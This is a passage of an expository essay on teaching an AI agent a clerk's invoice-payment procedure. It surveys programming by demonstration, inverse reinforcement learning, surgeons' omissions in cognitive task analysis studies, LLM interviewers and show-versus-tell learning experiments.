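examples to be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that a surviving rule is wrong in at most a share ε of future cases. For the 256 sign-off rules, an error rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, that comes to 86 invoices. The people who tried SMARTedit did not want to demonstrate more than one or two repetitions of a task. The guarantee would also be of little comfort to the clerk, because a rule that missed every changed account number would satisfy it as long as such invoices made up less than a tenth of the total.

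SMARTedit usually needed far fewer examples than such a bound suggests, because its designers restricted the possible rules and could make some more probable than others. On 18 of 30 editing tasks, it processed the rest of the file correctly after one or two demonstrations by one of the researchers. The task that needed the most demonstrations, converting a list of numbers from one format to another, took 19. Two rules gave the same result on every item before the nineteenth, which ran over the end of a row, and the program had favoured the wrong rule. Three demonstrations would have been enough if that item had come up earlier. SMARTedit also could not learn when to exit an inner loop, so the user had to specify this. Most of the six students who tried this assumed that the program would infer it, and only one completed the task with a nested loop.

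### Language models as a source of plausible rules

Language models offer a richer prior than hand-written heuristics. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets given requirements. In its main example, a person shows a robot how to collect laundry from two bedrooms with two sheets each. The person takes one sheet from the first room and both from the second, and puts them in the bins.

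The tool PROLEX first replaces individual objects with their types, so that the recording becomes a sequence such as "go to room, open bin, grab sheet". It then looks for short patterns of loops and options that could produce the sequence, on the assumption that simpler patterns are more likely to carry over to new cases. A loop that grabbed every sheet would need four grabs, but the recording has three, so the program must contain a condition. The sheets differ in properties such as cleanliness, colour and texture. A language model rates a condition about cleanliness as more probable than one about colour, because cleanliness has more to do with laundry bins.

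PROLEX can use the sheet the person left behind as evidence because it has a list of every object in the rooms and its properties. The clerk's log has no such list of the invoices the clerk passed over.

Within two minutes, PROLEX found a program that fitted the demonstrations in 80% of 120 simulated household tasks. In 81% of those solved tasks, or about 65% of all tasks, a single demonstration was enough to find the intended program. In the other solved tasks, the program found from one demonstration fitted the person's actions but wasn't the one they intended. Comparing the result with the intended program comes closer to measuring procedural fidelity than checking the final state of the room would, for example by counting collected sheets.

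Wang, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2023), in *Demo2Code*, use a language model for the whole inference. They state the goal as finding the most probable program θ given both an instruction l and a set of demonstrations D:

argmax_θ P(θ | l, D)

The system prompts a model instead of calculating these probabilities. The model summarises each demonstration repeatedly until only the main subtasks remain, merges the summaries into a written specification, and writes code from that specification and the original instruction. It outlines the program first, then fills in the functions that the outline calls.

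In a simulation of a robot arm moving blocks and cylinders, programs written from the instruction alone passed 19% of the tests, those from demonstrations alone 81%, and those from both 88%. The tests checked whether the arm reached every subgoal and respected every constraint. Wang and colleagues chose tasks in which the instruction omitted a detail, a physical constraint or a preference, so the low score for the instruction alone is unsurprising. They also produced the demonstrations by running code written from a detailed specification, so the demonstrations contained none of the slips and detours a person would make.

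In *Demo2Code*, adding a written instruction to demonstrations sometimes made the model do worse, although true information from a second source should not make an ideal Bayesian learner worse on average. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 that is now several generations old. When the task was to place one object on top of another, it passed 70% of the tests with demonstrations alone and 40% when it also had the instruction. In a cooking simulator, it could assemble two burgers in parallel from demonstrations alone, but it failed every time when it also had the instruction.

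### Inferring the goal behind the steps

An agent could also try to infer what the clerk wants to achieve and then work out the steps itself. If it knew that the clerk opens the payment history to catch fraud, it might know how to handle a new supplier with no history. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of such inferences. It represents a person's goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and tries to recover this function from the person's behaviour.

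Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the basic difficulty that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if every action earns a reward of zero, whatever the clerk does is optimal. More realistic goals can also lead to the same behaviour. Someone who wanted to prevent fraud and someone who only wanted to satisfy the auditor could both open the payment history every time.

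Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a choice of action for every situation. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

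They first show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the policy. So even an observer who had watched the clerk in every possible situation could attribute any goal to them.

The usual response to such results is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They show that this doesn't help. Three empty explanations are about as simple as any can be:

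- The clerk has no goals and just behaves this way.
- The clerk's goal is to do exactly what the clerk does, and they pursue it perfectly.
- The clerk's goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they fail perfectly.

Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces another of about the same complexity. For example, a clerk who competently protects the company's money behaves exactly like one who wants to lose it but always chooses the worst way to do so. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though what counts as reasonable is an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the empty ones.

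They conclude that observation has to be combined with what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of the clerk's behaviour given a goal is undefined until the agent has a prior over planners. Humans often agree about one another's goals, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that people's choices are partly random, in a mathematically specified way. They prove that watching someone pursue the same goals in sufficiently different environments can then resolve the ambiguity about what those goals are. Watching them under two discount factors, which set how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, can also resolve it. For the clerk, a different environment might be a month in which cash is short. But the proof relies on a known relation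 between goals and choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue cannot be learned from observation.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) avoids the problem with an algorithm that doesn't need to identify the expert's true goal. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the algorithm finds a policy that performs almost as well as the expert under that reward, even if it never recovers the weights. The guarantee covers performance, not whether the agent follows the expert's procedure, and it depends on someone having listed the right features. An agent whose features were speed and correct totals would have no reason to check bank details.

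The reversed goal is not a practical worry for an LLM agent in an accounts office, because models have learned from human text that clerks don't generally try to lose money. Lapses are a more realistic problem. If the recordings show the clerk paying two invoices on a busy Friday without opening the payment history, the agent has to decide whether the check is optional for some invoices or the clerk forgot it.

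### Contrasting examples and questions

An agent can learn more from two recordings that differ in one relevant feature than from many similar ones, as it did with the two sign-off invoices. But to choose such a pair, the clerk has to know which feature matters and think to show it. Li, Labutov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which untrained users were poor at producing examples that differed in useful ways.

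When someone taps an item that fits several descriptions, APPINITE holds back the tap and asks the user to explain the choice in words. If the answer still matches more than one item on the screen, it highlights them and asks what distinguishes the right one. In a preliminary study, 45 people narrated tasks on a simulated phone. The researchers discarded 32% of the responses as irrelevant or careless. Among the rest, 88% of the descriptions from people without detailed guidance included a reason that would apply to new data, such as choosing a film because it had the highest rating. With guidance and examples, 100% did.

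Six other people then tried APPINITE, and it produced the right description on the first attempt in 106 of 120 trials. The experimenter had pointed out which feature to mention, so this second study tested whether the system could interpret a reason, not whether people can give the real reasons for their own habits.

Questions also take up the user's time. An early version of Halbert's system asked the user to describe each item during recording, and he dropped this because it was distracting. With version spaces, an agent could ask less often, only when the surviving rules disagree about the case at hand. In the sign-off example, an agent that had seen one ordinary invoice would need to ask at most seven questions, one when each remaining kind of invoice first arrived. But it can only ask about differences that its rules represent. If none of them mentions disputes, they will all agree on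 an ordinary-looking invoice from a disputed supplier, and the agent will pay it without asking.

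## How much experts leave out when they describe their work

An agent with no rule about disputes can't ask about them, so the clerk has to supply the rule, either unprompted or because someone knew to ask. Researchers have measured how much experts omit when nobody prompts them, mostly by filming surgeons as they teach.

### What surgeons said while teaching

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck into the airway so that the patient can breathe. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how completely three experts at the University of Southern California taught it. The researchers filmed the lessons, then interviewed the three teachers using cognitive task analysis. They also interviewed three more surgeons, drew up a reference list of 46 steps, and compared what the teachers had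 said on film with that list.

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The teachers often named an action without explaining it, and described how to do only 13% of the actions on the list. The 73% omission rate for decisions is based on only three surgeons and five decisions, with 11 omissions out of a possible 15. If each surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the rate would have been 53%.

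Before the interviewer prompted them, the surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%), about as many as they had covered in their lessons. The questions in the structured interview raised the average to 31 (66%), which still left out a third of the steps.

An earlier study found similar gaps in the teaching of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons whose department regarded them as outstanding teachers. Each performed the procedure while a junior doctor watched. The researchers had told the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible.

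| Surgeon | Steps named | Steps explained | Decisions stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The list had 26 steps. The article gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others, but its appendix lists 16, which also fits the percentages better. If 16 is correct, Surgeon B stated four of the decisions.

The decisions include how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm and whether to use a hot or cold snare (a wire loop for removing growths). The choice of snare arises only if the patient has a growth to remove, so a surgeon whose patient had none had less reason to mention it. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that the surgeons might have recalled more if the case had been more difficult. Some of the omissions they counted may have the same cause as the gaps in the clerk's recording.

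### Where the figure of 70% comes from

*Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, states that "Experts omit about 70% of the decisions they make" when they describe a complex task, but it does not name a study to support this figure.

The most relevant experiment is *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), which asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one gave a cognitive task analysis interview. The four who relied on memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Steps counted as necessary if they appeared in the interview,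 which an eleventh surgeon had approved.

The other two studies found similar omission rates for decisions, averaging about 65% for colonoscopy and 73% for cricothyrotomy. So 70% is a fair summary of how many decisions about ten surgeons left out when they described three procedures to a closely connected group of researchers, but it is weak support for a general claim about experts. The figure also applies only to decisions, since the same surgeons mentioned about half of the actions.

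### What the interviewer asks

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, list the topics they covered when they interviewed six trauma surgeons about cricothyrotomy. The same topics would work for invoices:

| Topic | A question for the clerk | What the answer might add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should be true when you have finished? | Each invoice is paid once, to the right account |
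| Equipment | What do you need in front of you? | The supplier's payment history |
| Main steps | What are the stages, in order? | Choose an invoice, check it, pay it |
| When to do it and when not to | When would you leave an invoice unpaid? | When the company is in dispute with the supplier |
| Actions and decisions | What else could you do at this point, and what would make you do it? | Ask the manager about anything over 5,000 euros |
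| Standards | How would you know it had been done properly? | The manager's approval comes before the payment |

The question about alternatives is probably the most useful, because it covers the other paths and when to take them, which a single recording doesn't show.

A lighter version of the method began in military training. The US Navy Personnel Research and Development Center wanted its course designers to capture how people think during a task, but the existing techniques took too much labour and training. An article in The Psychologist describes the simplified interview. The interviewer and the expert first draw a simple diagram of the task. The interviewer then asks about the parts that require expertise, including concrete examples and why a beginner might struggle. The interviewer could ask the clerk to find the last invoice that looked wrong and explain what a new colleague would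 have missed.

The expert's answers still need checking. Campbell and colleagues turned each transcript into a written procedure, had the surgeon correct it, merged the six versions and sent the result to all six surgeons for another round of corrections. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their colonoscopy analysis, and they cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. A team including Carstens and Hallbeck, who studied the insertion of catheters into large veins, suggests that a linear and well-documented procedure may not need the full analysis. For the clerk's job, a colleague would probably get most of the procedure by asking the six questions for half an hour.

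### Whether experts have lost access to what they know

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to skills becoming automatic. A beginner starts with declarative knowledge, which consists of facts they can recall and state. Over years of practice, this becomes procedural knowledge of how to perform the task, which operates quickly and largely outside awareness, and the separate steps blend together. On this account, experts leave out decisions because they have "literally lost access" to them.

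That wording is too strong for much of what the researchers observed. The cricothyrotomy teachers added 11 steps, on average, when an interviewer asked the right questions, so they still had access to those steps but hadn't thought of them unprompted. Lost access could explain the 15 steps that remained missing, but so could differences in practice between surgeons. If a reference list combines several people's methods, a surgeon will appear to have omitted a step that only a colleague performs.

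If automation causes the omissions, people who have recently learned a procedure should omit fewer steps than people who have done it for twenty years. These studies could not test that prediction because both included only experts.

A surgeon who is teaching may also leave out details to avoid overwhelming a beginner. Sullivan and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking each surgeon for a complete description after the procedure, and report that the surgeons still left things out. But the percentages come from the filmed lessons, where the learner could also watch the surgeon's hands. A surgeon has little need to explain how to hold an instrument while the learner is watching, yet a comparison based on transcripts counts the missing explanation as an omission.

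### Lists that depend on who makes them

All three studies judged experts against a list of steps produced by the interview method being tested, and in the colonoscopy study the same three surgeons both supplied the list and were judged against it. If an interviewer draws out unnecessary steps, the list gets longer and every expert's omission rate goes up.

de Waard, Wessels and colleagues (2026), in *‘Making the Implicit Explicit’*, used a different method with a larger panel. They wrote down 17 steps of a caesarean section and asked South African obstetricians, in an anonymous survey, to rate these and suggest any that were missing. The 28 who answered the first round added 51 steps. In the second round, the panel agreed that eight of the additions were essential, although only three of the eight had come from more than one expert. Most of the panel had therefore recognised as essential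 several steps that they had not thought to suggest.

Automated skill does not explain all of these omissions. The eight steps include informing the anaesthetist, giving preventive antibiotics, and checking the swabs and instruments. Most of the panel had performed more than a thousand caesareans and knew that an anaesthetist takes part. They may not have thought of informing the anaesthetist as a step of the operation, or may have seen no need to fill in an optional box. The colonoscopy list similarly begins with obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might regard as too obvious to mention or as outside the procedure itself.

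The panel's answers also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Opening the rectus sheath, a layer of tissue in the abdominal wall, scored 5.3 out of 7 in the second round, too low to count as essential. In the third round, the experts had to choose between "essential", "substep" and "exclude", and the same step qualified as essential. A surgeon who didn't mention it would therefore have left out an essential step by the third round's list, but not by the second's.

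### Whether the extra steps help a learner

If what experts leave out matters, people should learn a procedure better from instruction that includes it. Campbell and colleagues tested this with 26 medical students and junior surgeons, randomly assigning 12 to a cricothyrotomy lesson based on the interviews and 14 to the usual lesson. Both groups had a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice. Five surgeons then watched each trainee operate on a model and scored the performance against a checklist, without knowing which lesson the trainee had received.

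The trainees whose lesson included the elicited steps and decisions averaged 17.75 points out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others. The article reports a p-value of 0.006, and a two-sided test on the published averages gives about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The checklist measured whether the trainees carried out the right steps correctly and in order, which is close to procedural fidelity. It did not directly measure whether a patient would have survived.

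The gap has other possible explanations, though. The two groups' instructors were matched for experience and teaching evaluations, but the one who taught the interview-based lesson had also been one of the six surgeons interviewed. The group given that lesson also had a written aid to follow during practice. The checklist came from the same interviews as the lesson, so that group had in effect studied the marking scheme. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

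The trainees also rated their confidence in different parts of the operation from 0 to 10. The biggest gap between the groups was in knowing when not to operate, with averages of 9.0 and 5.1. The clerk's prompt omits this kind of condition about disputed suppliers, but confidence is a poor measure of whether someone would recognise such a case. The article also gives inconsistent group sizes, with 12 and 14 in the text but 10 and 21 in the table of confidence ratings.

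A trial at Imperial College London makes it less likely that the benefit is limited to one research group. According to OrthoEvidence's summary, *Cognitive Task Analysis improves understanding of femoral IM nailing*, researchers randomly assigned 22 medical students to learn how to repair a broken thigh bone with a metal rod, using either a teaching tool based on cognitive task analysis or a standard manual. The students who used the tool understood the procedure better. The comparison is useful here because a manual is closer to a written prompt than a lecture is. But the trial tested a whole teaching package, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from including decisions that experts would otherwise have left out.

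### From the operating theatre to the office

Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. Sullivan and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Chao and Salvendy, which examined how the share of procedural knowledge researchers acquire about diagnosis, debugging and interpretation depends on how many experts they consult. Debugging is more comparable to office software work than surgery is. Yu and Zhao's interviews with bank experts, described earlier, are closer still to the clerk's work, but they did not measure how much the experts had initially left out.

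The surgical percentages don't transfer directly to prompts. Someone who types a prompt can reread it and add what they forgot, which a surgeon in the middle of a procedure cannot do. But people may write far less than they would say, and the reader of a prompt can't watch them do the task. The surgical studies don't show whether the advantage of rereading outweighs these disadvantages.

Surgeons rarely explained how to perform an action, but the clerk has little need to explain how to click "Pay" to an agent that can already operate the software. Missing decisions are a more serious problem in an office, because the agent can't infer a local approval limit from general competence. The finding from surgery that applies best to office work is that the same person gives a fuller account when asked about alternatives and exceptions than when asked only to describe the job.

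### Interviews conducted by language models

An LLM could ask those questions at much lower cost than a trained analyst. Most work on LLM interviewers comes from requirements elicitation, in which developers ask people what planned software should do. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes two earlier chatbots that conduct such interviews, LLMREI-long and LLMREI-short. It also describes a project that tries to improve a model's follow-up questions by guiding it with mistakes that interviewers make. The paper's own approach gives the model a structured record of interviewing experience to use in choosing questions.

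The clerk's case shows why such guidance is needed. A model that only follows up on what the clerk says will ask about the 5,000-euro limit but may never get to disputes. Working through the topics in the table will lead it to ask when an invoice should stay unpaid, even though nothing in the prompt suggests that question.

*Expert Mind* (2026), a system for preserving the knowledge of energy-sector experts, combines structured interviews adapted from cognitive task analysis with recordings of the experts thinking aloud as they solve problems. It makes what they say and write searchable for others. Thinking aloud ties the account to a real case, and the interview can then cover cases that didn't come up.

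To show that an LLM interviewer closes the gap measured in the surgical studies, researchers would need to compare an expert's unprompted account with the one they give after the interview, and check both against what the expert does. Checking what the expert does is important because people sometimes agree to plausible but false accounts of their own actions, and an LLM can easily suggest such accounts.

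*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) has models study experts' past decisions and write out the tacit knowledge behind them, instead of interviewing the experts, because interviews depend on experts being able to put their reasoning into words. A model given a few hundred invoices that the clerk had accepted or queried might find that the clerk queries round sums from new suppliers, which the clerk had never mentioned. But several rules may fit the same decisions, as they did with the sign-off invoices, so a fluent explanation may describe the wrong one.

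## Experiments in which people teach by showing or by telling

The studies of surgeons had no independent record of the correct procedure, since their reference lists also came from surgeons. Psychologists can avoid this problem by making up a small rule, giving it to one person and having that person teach it to another, in words or by example. They then know what the learner should have learned. Because they decide who teaches in which way, they can attribute differences in learning to the method. But the rules in these experiments are about coloured shapes and tiles, which are much simpler than invoices.

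### Teachers who can't see what the learner sees

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had pairs of people play ten rounds of a computer game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The twenty objects lay in four clusters, and the learner had time to visit only one. The learner could see the objects' shapes and colours but not their values. Triangles were worth nothing, while circles gained points and squares lost them, with the colour determining how many.

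After each round, a teacher who could see the values tried to help the learner. Some teachers typed messages of any length, to which the learner could not reply. Others replayed the same round, with the same time limit, while the learner watched. The researchers also varied whether teachers could see the learner's shapes and colours next to the values. Teachers who saw only the values might know that an object in the top left corner was worth 9 points, but not that it was a pink circle. For comparison, two further groups played alone.

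| Who played | Average total score |
|---|---|
| Alone, seeing the values | 168 |
| With demonstrations, teacher saw only values | 105 |
| With messages, teacher saw shapes and colours too | 100 |
| With demonstrations, teacher saw shapes and colours too | 98 |
| With messages, teacher saw only values | 59 |
| Alone, seeing only shapes and colours | 59 |

Messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours helped learners no more than having no teacher. These teachers referred to positions or to what the learner had just done, as in "first one was -7", which doesn't help much in the next round. Teachers who could see the colours wrote general rules such as "pink is high positive". Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see the shapes and colours, because the learner could see them on whatever the teacher collected.

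The clerk could have the same problem if they wrote "skip the invoices in red" for an agent that reads the list through a programming interface, where the invoices have no color. A recording avoids this problem only if it identifies the invoices in a way the agent can use. Screen coordinates, for example, would not help this agent.

Demonstrations and messages led to similar scores when the teacher could see everything, but the learners learned different things. Sumers and colleagues used learners' choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much each learner valued each shape, colour and combination. Those who watched demonstrations had a stronger preference for circles in general. Only those who received messages from teachers with a full view gave enough weight to the best combination (pink circles for half the pairs and yellow circles for the rest). When a teacher collects three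 circles and scores 18 points, the demonstration doesn't show that two were worth 8 points each and the third only 2.

The researchers concluded that demonstration is more robust and language is more precise. But the messages were precise only about what the teachers chose to mention. Many teachers named the most valuable objects straight away but only much later, or never, mentioned that triangles were worthless.

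### Rules that combine several features

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) later examined how the difficulty of the rule affects the comparison. They used a similar game in which each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. This made eight kinds of object, like the eight kinds of invoice in the sign-off example, each worth either +1 or −1. At the end, the learners gave the value of each kind. This measured their knowledge of the rule directly, whereas a learner can score well with a rule that is only roughly right.

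In the first experiment, 208 pairs completed all ten rounds. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Intermediate rules combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest used all three. Learners did worse as the rules became harder, especially those who learned from demonstrations. The researchers' regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate rules and 3.6 times for the hardest.

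Learners who had watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that all triangles are good and everything else is bad. An agent could make the same mistake if the office required sign-off only for large invoices from new suppliers, and the agent concluded from the recordings that new suppliers always need sign-off. The evidence for this tendency is weak (p = 0.045), and some teachers may have simplified the rule on purpose to help their partner score. An LLM can also reread every example, unlike these learners.

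The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why language did better. The researchers again hid the shapes, colours and fills from some teachers, which again harmed the messages but not the demonstrations. One teacher responded by listing the value of every object in every round. With the simple rule, all groups did well on the final questions, but before that, pairs whose teacher wrote without seeing the features scored lower than pairs using demonstrations. With the intermediate rule, only messages from teachers who could see the features worked well.

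Language therefore had an advantage because it had words for the relevant features that both people could connect to what they saw. In the clerk's office, "suppliers in dispute" is a precise phrase only if the agent can find out which suppliers those are. If the accounting system has no field for disputes, adding the rule to the prompt will not be enough.

Sumers and colleagues also asked players how difficult they found the game. With the intermediate rule, teachers who gave demonstrations thought it was easy, while their learners thought it was hard. Teachers and learners who used messages largely agreed on the difficulty. This suggests that people who record a demonstration may be poor judges of how much it conveys. Writing is harder for teachers because they have to work out what the learner needs to know, but they may at least notice the difficulty.

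### Doing a task and showing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, studied the difference between doing a task and showing it to someone else. For example, someone cooking a chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on, but when teaching a beginner they might wash them slowly and make sure the beginner is watching.

They describe a teacher as someone who predicts what an observer would infer from each possible demonstration, using Bayes' rule, and chooses accordingly:

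P(teacher gives demonstration | rule) ∝ P(observer infers rule | demonstration)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative demonstrations. At 0 the teacher picks at random, and at high values they almost always pick the most informative one. For example, a teacher with a high α would prefer to teach even numbers with 2, 18 and 202 rather than 2, 2 and 2.

The clerk's payment to Brandt Office Supplies was more like 2, 2 and 2, since it gave "pay the earliest due" only a 31% probability among the four candidate rules. Suppose the clerk could instead record a list of four invoices in which the one due first is in the third row and is for a small sum. Only "pay the earliest due" and "pick at random" would then fit, and the first would have an 80% probability. A teacher would choose the second list 72% of the time with α = 1, and 95% of the time with α = 3. A clerk who is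 just doing the work records whichever list is on the screen.

To test whether people behave like this model, Ho and colleagues had 58 people move across a grid to a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles were either safe or deducted 2 points each, depending on the round, and the researchers told everyone which colours were safe. Half the participants simply played for points. The others also knew that someone would watch their moves and then have to cross a different grid, and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's points.

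People who only played took short routes, while those who were teaching made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between two safe colours. On average, the teachers revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups won about the same number of points, so points alone would not distinguish them, even though their routes gave a learner very different amounts of information.

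Extra steps carried no penalty in that game, so detours were an easy way to teach. A later experiment in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) deducted a point for each step. Green tiles could make the player jump two squares instead of moving one, and the demonstrator had to convey whether this happened usually or only sometimes. People teaching still made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people who only played, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on a tile with a 10-point penalty.

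### Whether observers learn more from showing

The detours helped observers. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed new participants the 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching. Telling observers that their partner was trying to show them the safe colours, whether or not this was true, raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. In the experiment with green tiles, the odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the demonstrator had been teaching, and telling observers about the teaching made no detectable difference.

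A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, yet even it learned the values of the tiles better from people who were teaching. So most of the benefit seems to come from what the demonstrator does. A recording tool would therefore probably gain more from helping people choose and perform better demonstrations than from telling the model that a recording is meant as a lesson.

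An observer's assumptions can matter more when a step looks odd. In a 2013 experiment by Király and others, which Ho and colleagues reanalyse, infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with their head. The adult's hands were either free or holding a blanket. When the adult first called the infant by name, infants copied the head touch more often if the adult's hands were free. Without this cue, the researchers detected no such difference. The infants apparently treated the head movement as part of the lesson when the adult was teaching and could have used a hand.

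An agent faces a similar question if the clerk finds a supplier by scrolling through a long list. The clerk may have had a reason to scroll if the search box was working, but if it was broken that day, the agent should probably ignore the scrolling. To tell which, the agent needs to know what else the clerk could have done, and a log of clicks doesn't contain that.

### Recordings of ordinary work

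A log of a clerk's normal working day records someone doing the work, not teaching it. The clerk takes a short route through the software and has no reason to linger over a decision. Many such logs may cover unusual cases by chance, but nobody selected them to rule out a wrong interpretation. A clerk who records one payment to teach an agent can choose a list in which the first invoice is not the one due earliest, include an invoice over 5,000 euros, and open a disputed invoice and close it without paying.

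It is less certain that people will do this without help. In the 2023 game by Sumers and colleagues, 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations (75%) simply earned the highest possible score. In the 2020 game, demonstrators' scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone and could see the values, and the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where demonstrators scored less than they could have. These results appear to conflict with those from the coloured tiles, since all of these people were trying to teach.

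Differences between the games could explain this. Sumers and colleagues' teachers had eight seconds per demonstration, which left little time for detours. Their best route was also informative, because it took them to good objects and past bad ones, whereas the shortest route to the yellow tile might not touch a coloured tile. A demonstration with the highest score can still contain a hint. In one round of the 2023 game, most teachers collected five good objects in one corner and then headed for the next best corner. They may have been pointing that corner out to the learner or just trying to win more points.

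Real office work also limits what a demonstrator can do. The clerk can't send money to a fraudster just to show why bank details are checked. With a test copy of the accounting system, the clerk could show more instructive examples, including an invoice with a changed account number.

A demonstration with detours can also mislead an agent that copies it too closely. The observers in these experiments had to work out which tiles were safe, so they did not need to repeat the demonstrator's route. But if a clerk opens the payment history twice for emphasis, a macro recorded from that demonstration will open it twice every time. Ho and colleagues point out that showing differs from doing only when the lesson has to carry over to other situations. If the learner will repeat exactly the same task, the best demonstration is to do it efficiently.

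### Neural networks as teachers and learners

Telling may work so well for people in experiments because they already share a language. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this advantage in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* by using small neural networks that had to develop their own way of communicating. Each object's value was the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. A student network chose one of three objects. A teacher network was given the values of all the colours and shapes but not the three objects the student would choose from.

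In one version, the teacher sent up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, and the two networks had to develop meanings for them during training. In the other, the teacher sent two demonstrations, each showing three objects and its choice among them. The researchers then tested the pairs of networks on value assignments not used in training.

Demonstrations worked better with three colours and three shapes, but language worked better with four or more of each. The students that relied on language did about as well with five of each as with four, and slightly worse with six, while those that relied on demonstrations got steadily worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations. Going from three of each to six raises the number of ways to choose three objects from 84 to 7,140, but only doubles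 the number of colours and shapes whose value a message might describe, from 6 to 12.

The result for the easiest task is weaker evidence for demonstrations than it seems. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 assignments of values, and the networks trained on about 29 of them. Language and demonstrations did about equally well on those 29, but the language failed to carry over to the rest, perhaps because training on so few examples did not require the networks to develop general meanings. An LLM already has a language, so this would not be a reason to prefer a demonstration for an easy task. The experiments with people found no comparable advantage for demonstrations on simple rules when teachers could see the relevant features.

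The simulation's results match those of the human experiments on harder rules, and they also support deliberate showing. With four colours and four shapes, demonstrations selected by the teacher worked better than random ones. Students reached nearly their best performance after about two selected demonstrations, whereas with random ones they kept improving as the number grew. Recordings of ordinary work resemble the random demonstrations in that no teacher selected them, so an agent might need many more recordings than selected demonstrations.

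When the networks had trained on only 5% of the possible assignments, students that relied on demonstrations did no better than chance, but those that received messages still did clearly better. This doesn't contradict the human games, where messages lost more of their effectiveness than demonstrations did when the teacher had less information. The human teachers knew the exact values but lacked the means to describe the objects, whereas the undertrained networks could still roughly describe colours and shapes. In one run, the teacher used just two different messages, which must have conveyed something general about which colours and shapes were good. Because the teacher and student trained together, the student also had less practice, so the poor results don't come only from a less competent teacher.

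These findings all depend on tasks that involve a single choice, and it is hard to say how many symbols can be fairly compared with two demonstrations. But Yu and colleagues tried other lengths and found the same overall pattern.

### Tasks with an order of steps

Learners in these games learned which objects or tiles were good, or how a tile worked, and could then plan their own moves. None of the games required them to learn a sequence of steps. The clerk's agent, however, has to make sure the bank check and the approval come before the payment over many actions, even on days when paying first would cause no problem.

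Experiments on making stone tools come closer to this, because a novice has to carry out a series of physical actions. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (2018) summarises an experiment by Morgan and others with five conditions, ranging from working out the method alone to being taught with gestures and speech. Skills passed on more efficiently in conditions that allowed more communication, but each condition had only six to eight tutor–apprentice pairs. The condition with speech also included gestures, so the experiment did not test words against demonstrations.

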